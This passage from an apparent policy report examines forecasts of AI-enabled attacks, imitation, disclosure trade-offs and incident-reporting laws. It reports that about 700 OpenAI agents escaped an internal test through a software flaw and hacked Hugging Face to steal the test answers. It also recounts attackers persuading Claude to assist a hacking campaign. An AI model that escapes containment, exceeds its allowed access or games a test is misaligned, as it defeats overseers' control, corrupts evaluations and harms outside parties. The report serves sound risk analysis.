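The other test was a trial, run by the non-profit Active Site, of whether AI helped novices in a real laboratory. The 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three tasks. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would succeed, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 40% and 30%.

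If the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages correspond to roughly four successes with AI and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. It also tested models from mid-2025. The 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

None of this tests the 0.3% estimate. Even if the true risk were 3%, 2028 would most likely pass without an epidemic.

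### Forecasts of AI-enabled cyberattacks

On 19 December 2025, five weeks after Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question that cited it. *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. Sixty-seven people took part. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that the crowd forecast fell from 20% on 12 January to 15% about a month later. Most of that fall would be expected simply because less time remained. The final forecast was 4%, and no such attack happened.

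This result is almost no evidence about whether anyone imitated GTG-1002. The question's rules excluded espionage that did not disrupt anything, so an exact copy of the campaign would not have counted. They also excluded attacks by criminals. Mexico is in the G20, and the breach of its agencies happened partly while the question was open, but investigators did not attribute the breach to a state.

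An earlier question on the forecasting site Metaculus set an even higher bar. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely blame such a disaster on an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a "partial" grade to the forecast that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency NATO or United Nations debate on AI security. It does so because the Security Council discussed AI risks in September. Nobody had established that an attack prompted the discussion, so "wrong" would be a fairer grade.

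Forecasters have a longer record of predicting what AI can do than how people will misuse it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. Their median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, was 62%, but the actual score was 82%. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, which it did. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it also did. The ratings reflect OpenAI's view of its models' risks, not how many people misuse them.

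Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to connect such test scores to actual harm. For each of nine kinds of attack, they built a risk model that multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They estimated how each number would change as AI scored higher on Cybench and another benchmark. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage.

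Murray and colleagues warn against treating these results as predictions. Nine human experts estimated the effects for only one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies. The estimates for the other kinds came from AI models simulating experts. Where both kinds of estimate exist, the human estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

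Copycats would appear in the model as an increase in the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues note that a higher success rate might attract more attackers, and an expert could allow for that in an estimate. But the model does not use one year's successes to calculate the next year's number of attackers, so its forecast could leave out a sixfold increase like the one in the earlier example.

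The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly, and to $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. Losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and at that pace they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, more than either forecast. The experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but they could have reached these numbers without assuming any copycat attacks.

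The same panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The estimate includes accidents, such as AI errors in critical infrastructure, so it is not a forecast of misuse alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises evidence and does not forecast the number of attacks. It found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" in cyberattacks without people, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. The intrusion at Hugging Face came five months after the report. The report also found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real risk from biological and chemical weapons, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Both findings are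 about what AI lets people do, so they help estimate the background rate but not R.

### Two opposite errors

White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*, shows that forecasts based on past events can be too low or too high. In 1864, nobody had assassinated an American president, so a forecaster relying on the record would have expected no assassinations over the next 40 years. Assassins had killed three presidents by the end of 1901. A forecaster in 1902 using the previous 40 years would have expected five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

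The first error, treating "it has never happened" as strong evidence of safety, is especially serious when the background rate of attacks is growing. If the rate doubles every six months, nearly all the chances for an attack are recent, so even an endless record without an attack is no stronger evidence than about nine months without one at today's rate. Such a record would not rule out a current rate of four attacks a year at the usual 95% confidence level.

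A period without attacks can also make forecasters look better than they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions that 169 experts and superforecasters answered in 2022. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Such a rule will do well until the first attack, the event that matters most. A great deal did change on four tests of AI progress, and superforecasters had given those outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

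Murray and colleagues point out that multiplying the current number of attackers gives no useful forecast for an attack that does not happen today, because that number is zero. Righetti instead uses rates from other rare violence, such as mass shootings and assassination attempts on presidents. The resulting forecast depends heavily on which comparisons seem apt, but other people can see and dispute that choice.

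The second error is to expect a wave of copycat attacks after every first attack. Many analysts made this error after the Tokyo sarin attack. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. That forecast could be considered correct if the 2007 chlorine bombings in Iraq count as such an attack.

Forecasters are likely to overestimate how often a first success leads to a wave of attacks if they count only the cases that are well remembered. Cooper's hijacking, CryptoLocker and Maze are famous partly because so many people followed them. Fewer people remember Popp's ransomware of 1989, or the drones that Hezbollah launched in 2006, which had no recorded successor for eight years.

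One forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* starts with a historical base rate and adjusts it for current circumstances. After a first AI-enabled attack, the most important adjustment is for how hard the attack is to copy. Someone forecasting imitations of an AI-run hacking campaign should look mainly at methods that spread as software, while someone forecasting biological attacks should give more weight to Aum Shinrikyo's failures and to the record of biological attacks since then.

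### Indicators worth tracking

Useful indicators should help separate growth in the background from imitation. The table suggests some for each kind of attack.

| Kind of attack | Signs that the background is growing | Signs of imitation |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run hacking | Falling cost per successful breach, less human help per breach, and more free attack frameworks | Prompts that mention an earlier attack, or distinctive instructions that recur after publication |
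| AI-assisted fraud and extortion | Cheaper rented services and rising losses per victim | Unconnected gangs that adopt the same unusual threat within months |
| Industrial sabotage | AI agents that get from office networks into control systems | Attacks on the same type of equipment soon after a publicised success |
| Biological attacks | Novices who do better with AI in repeated laboratory trials, and weak screening of DNA orders | More threats, hoaxes and attempts to get materials after a publicised case |
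| Bombings and drone attacks | Attackers who rely on AI for steps that used to defeat people like them | Statements that name an earlier attacker, or the same choice of target and device |

Laboratory trials are among the better indicators because forecasters have said in advance how the results would change their risk estimates. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They expected only 7% of novices to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, so a result near 25% would surprise them.

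The FBI's fraud total for 2026 will be an early check on the expert panel's forecasts of $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. But the total also includes crimes committed without AI, and a few very large thefts could raise it even if the number of criminals doesn't grow.

Some indicators of which users are dangerous will become less useful. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the techniques people ask a model for distinguish the most dangerous users. The company expects these requests to reveal less as AI agents put techniques together for anyone.

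Lists of AI incidents need to be read carefully because some entries are not attacks. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, for example, logged a news article as a hazard because it predicted AI-enabled attacks (OECD, *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026*, 2025). A count of every entry would therefore rise when journalists wrote more predictions, even if attacks did not.

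Recording both the date of each attack and the date it became public helps identify copycats. Outsiders can copy only attacks they have heard about, so a study that used attack dates alone could count attackers as imitators even if they struck before the first attack became public.

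## What to publish about a new kind of attack

Whoever discovers a new kind of attack can influence how many people imitate it, and how well other potential victims can prepare, by choosing what to publish. A victim has the traces the attackers left on its computers, an AI developer has the prompts they used, and a government may have neither unless somebody shares them.

### Four choices

The discoverer can keep quiet, tell selected defenders, announce the attack without explaining it, or publish a full technical report.

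| Choice | What other attackers learn | What defenders learn | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing, unless the attackers talk or someone else finds out | Nothing beyond the organisation that found the attack | Nothing |
| Private sharing | Nothing at first, though a larger circle is more likely to leak | Members of the circle learn what to look for, and everyone else learns nothing | Members can test the claim against their own records |
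| Public notice without methods | That the attack is possible, and perhaps what it gained | That they should be worried, but not what to look for | Very little |
| Full technical report | That the attack is possible, and much of how to do it | How to recognise the attack and often how to block it | Most of the claim |

Even if nothing is published about a method, the people who invented it can still use it, teach it or sell it. Sharing the details privately mainly helps large organisations, because a small hospital or a town council is unlikely to be in the group that receives them.

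Many disclosures combine several of these choices. Anthropic, for instance, published an outline of the GTG-1002 attack but shared the indicators of compromise privately. A discoverer can also start with one choice and move to another. Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell its maker first and the public later.

### A test with numbers

Suppose that without publication, attackers would make 100 attempts over the next year and 10 would succeed. If publication raises the number of attempts to 150, it reduces harm only if defenders bring the success rate below 6.7%. At 8%, 12 attempts would succeed instead of 10.

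In general, publication reduces the number of successful attacks if

(attempts after ÷ attempts before) × (success rate after ÷ success rate before) < 1

The 6.7% threshold changes under different assumptions. If defenders need three months to respond but the extra attackers start immediately, the success rate for the rest of the year has to be below 5.6%. If the news would have leaked anyway and brought half of the extra attempts, staying silent would have led to 12.5 successes, so the threshold rises to 8.3%. If the newcomers are less skilled and succeed half as often as the original attackers, the original attackers' success rate only has to fall below 8%.

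Nobody has measured these numbers for AI-run attacks. The number of attempts without publication is the least certain because careful attackers may go unnoticed.

The success rate per target was at most about 13% for GTG-1002, about 8% for the AI agents of September 2026 and zero for the agent that chose its own targets. A rate of 10% is therefore plausible for a good attacker. It is probably too high for a typical one, because successful attacks are more likely to make the news.

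The increase in attempts depends on how much attackers imitate each other. If all copying depended on publicity, publicising every attack would raise 100 attempts to 143 at an R of 0.3, the top of the plausible range for AI-run attacks, and the threshold success rate would be 7.0%. At an R of 0.1, there would be 111 attempts and the threshold would be 9.0%. Bilge and Dumitras found that publishing a software flaw can increase attacks far more. If attempts rose tenfold, the success rate would have to be below 1%.

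How far the success rate falls depends on whether defenders can do anything with what they learn.

### Why software flaws are a special case

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps defenders more than attackers. Much of its reasoning also applies to reports of attacks.

Publication helps attackers little if they would have discovered the same thing themselves, or if they lack the skill to use it. Attackers gain most when they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who is in that zone depends on what is published. A new idea is most useful to experts who had nearly thought of it, while finished code is most useful to people who could not have written it. A state that already had a framework similar to GTG-1002's would learn little from a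 report on it. The report might be more useful to someone like the French-speaking thief in Cisco Talos' logs, who was skilled enough to turn published research into working tools.

Defenders gain from publication only if an effective defence exists and is easy to distribute. Both are usually true for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy offers limited protection. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think it is often right to publish software flaws once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

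Physical weaknesses can be much harder to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use. The only complete fix was to replace the systems, building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, so research on how to make them may help attackers more than doctors. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build better shelters.

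Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Software might detect the fake, but someone would have to monitor calls to use it, and attackers could train their own systems to evade it. They tentatively concluded, from examples rather than measurements, that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases. They deliberately left out the other benefits of openness.

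In some ways, AI-run hacking is easier to defend against than a faked voice. The attackers rely on software flaws and stolen passwords, and organisations can fix the flaws and change the passwords. If the attackers use a commercial AI model, its developer can also strengthen the safeguards for every user at once, as Anthropic did after GTG-1002. No developer can do this for copies of a model that attackers have already downloaded. Anthropic could have strengthened its safeguards without publishing anything, so the security benefit of its report had to come from what other companies did.

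The fraud service EvilTokens is more like the faked voice. It exploited a legitimate sign-in method and people's trust in their colleagues, so there was no single flaw to patch.

### Lessons from suicide reporting

The best evidence that changes in reporting can reduce imitation comes from news coverage of suicide. Suicides on Vienna's underground railway increased in the 1980s, and newspapers covered them dramatically. In 1987, Austrian experts issued guidelines asking journalists to avoid sensational stories and details of the method. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck reported in 1998 that suicides and attempts on the railway fell by roughly 80% within six months and then stayed low.

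One city with no comparison group is weak evidence, since numbers often fall after an unusually bad period. Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck (2007) later studied all of Austria and estimated that there were about 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines, with the clearest effect in regions where newspapers cooperated most. That reduction was only a few per cent of all suicides in the country, so the guidelines seem to have affected one heavily publicised method much more than the total.

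Other research supports leaving out the method. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) combined studies of what happened after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. Suicides rose by 13% in the following weeks. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%.

These findings probably apply best to attacks that need little preparation and that lone people carry out partly for attention, such as driving into a crowd. Jetter's finding that news coverage increases terrorism is consistent with this. These findings apply much less well to hacking for money or intelligence. Less prominent coverage will not make a spy agency lose interest, and hackers also get their news from security companies and each other, whereas the Austrian guidelines needed only a few editors to cooperate.

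Leaving out the method is also much more harmful in security reporting than in suicide reporting, because defenders often need to know how an attack worked, whereas readers rarely need to know how a person died. The advice about tone is easier to adopt. Journalists can avoid making attackers sound brilliant or unstoppable and report how many attempts failed. American hijackers seem to have copied successful hijackings but not failed ones, so accurate accounts of failed attacks should attract few imitators and may deter some.

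### How the choices worked out for GTG-1002 and EvilTokens

Critics of the GTG-1002 report thought Anthropic had told defenders too little. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." He also said existing security products could detect the techniques. If so, defenders needed indicators of compromise to look for past break-ins, but not to block new ones.

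Jen Easterly wanted prompts, code samples and examples of the AI's failures. These would have helped outsiders judge the claim that AI did most of the work. The prompts and code would also have been the most useful to imitators. Examples of failures would have been safer to publish, though they might have shown imitators which mistakes to avoid.

Anyone who read the headline learned that such an attack was possible. Anthropic predicted in its report that the techniques "will proliferate", and used this to argue that companies should share more information about threats. The report also explained how the attackers had persuaded Claude to help them. Other AI developers could use this to improve their safeguards, but attackers could try the same approach on other models the day the report came out.

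By the numerical test, a report like this could easily raise the number of attempts without lowering the success rate much. Whether it did more good than harm therefore depends largely on how Anthropic's partners used the indicators they received privately, and the public has no way to find that out.

Anthropic was more open in September 2026, when it published indicators of compromise for the Russian group GTG-20006 and named the malicious programs the group had used. The group's AI agents could rebuild those programs, so published signatures may go out of date quickly. Attackers can also use the signatures to see what defenders know, but defenders can still use them to find past break-ins.

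The EvilTokens case shows how hard it is to measure the effect of a full technical report. According to Cisco Talos, by April 2026, the month after Sekoia published its analysis, Sekoia had documented about 500 web domains and more than 1,000 phishing pages connected with EvilTokens. This gave defenders a long list of addresses to block, but Check Point Research found that the sellers sped up their work on AI features that spring.

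This does not show that exposure caused the expansion. EvilTokens had been on sale for only about two months and would probably have added features anyway. The publicity could have brought in new customers, or the blocked pages could have driven customers away and forced the sellers to improve their product. To find out, researchers would need to know how many customers and stolen inboxes the service had before and after March, and preferably how a similar service that wasn't exposed fared.

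### The case for openness

Supporters of openness argue first that defenders cannot prepare for attacks they know nothing about. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its models and hopes its reports will help other developers recognise similar behaviour on their own systems. Shevlane and Dafoe describe earlier versions of this argument. Rowan Zellers and colleagues built an AI model to write fake news and released it so people could develop defences. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such models to expose and guard against misuse.

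Openness also lets outsiders check what companies say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early, but people may get hurt if they wait. Requiring companies to disclose evidence about risks, and letting governments verify it, should help lawmakers make better decisions. Two of the report's authors have a stake in the subject, since one now works at Anthropic and the other at the California office that receives incident reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think-tank AEI, also supports mandatory transparency, on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

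Voluntary threat reports are a poor check on the companies that write them. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* describes a case from Anthropic's September report in which someone asked Claude for help with a grant application to study the chikungunya virus. Anthropic was suspicious partly because of the institution involved, but did not name it, so readers cannot judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. One person complained on X that the company had again said things "that cannot be verified".

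The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a stronger argument for outside checks, because the attackers were OpenAI's own AI agents. According to Mission Local, the agents used a software flaw to get out of an internal test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI disclosed the incident and let in investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. But it limited their review to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

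### The case for restraint

People who favour restraint do not usually want complete secrecy. In 2019, OpenAI released smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 but delayed the largest, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake text in bulk. Two master's students soon built and published their own version, partly to show that the delay was pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a delay can still hold back imitators with less skill and computing power.

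They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned this way, all the dangerous research would be published. They suggest asking instead which decision would be best if the whole field made it. A security company racing its competitors to describe a new attack could ask the same question.

Anthropic argues for disclosing misuse, but it kept the GTG-1002 indicators private. Withholding details seems easier to justify for biological weapons, where a published method may help attackers for years before anyone has a defence. Zawahiri's remark that warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to germ weapons suggests that even a warning without a method can do harm.

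On hacking, few people on either side object to telling defenders privately about a new attack, and few want to publish working attack code before a fix exists. The two sides disagree mainly about how long to wait before telling everyone else and who should decide.

### What the law requires

The European Union and three American states have laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents to the authorities. Those reports do not have to be public.

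The EU's AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), counts an incident as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

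Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). High-risk systems include those used in hiring or policing, but ordinary programming tools usually would not count. Article 55 is more relevant to companies such as Anthropic, because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission.

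Theft of personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but it is less clear whether theft of trade secrets would. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether this exemption covers the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a laboratory test and ended on another company's servers.

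The European Commission originally expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, it proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, so companies may not have to start reporting on the original date.

California's SB 53 gives developers of the largest AI models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the report covers the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A report with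 so little detail could alert officials but would be of limited use to defenders.

The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same four pieces of information but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's law has the same deadline and effective date as New York's, though some duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires yearly audits by independent outsiders.

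Most of the known AI-run attacks would probably fall outside these state laws. All three define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks only if the AI carries them out unsupervised. The GTG-1002 campaign caused no known injuries, and people supervised it. EvilTokens ran partly on freely available models that are almost certainly too small for the laws to cover.

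Even the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report in California, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August (Mission Local). That month, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The public will see very little of what companies report in California. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reports that even the copies sent to lawmakers may be partly redacted. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that combines the incidents without identifying the companies. The summary could help forecasters count incidents, but it will not let anyone check a particular company's account.

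For individual cases, the public has to rely on voluntary disclosures, investigations by outsiders and databases compiled from them. The OECD's *AI-Augmented EvilTokens Phishing Campaign Compromises Hundreds Daily* (2026) is an entry in one such database, which classifies incidents from news articles. If a company reports an incident confidentially and no journalist hears of it, the database will not include it.
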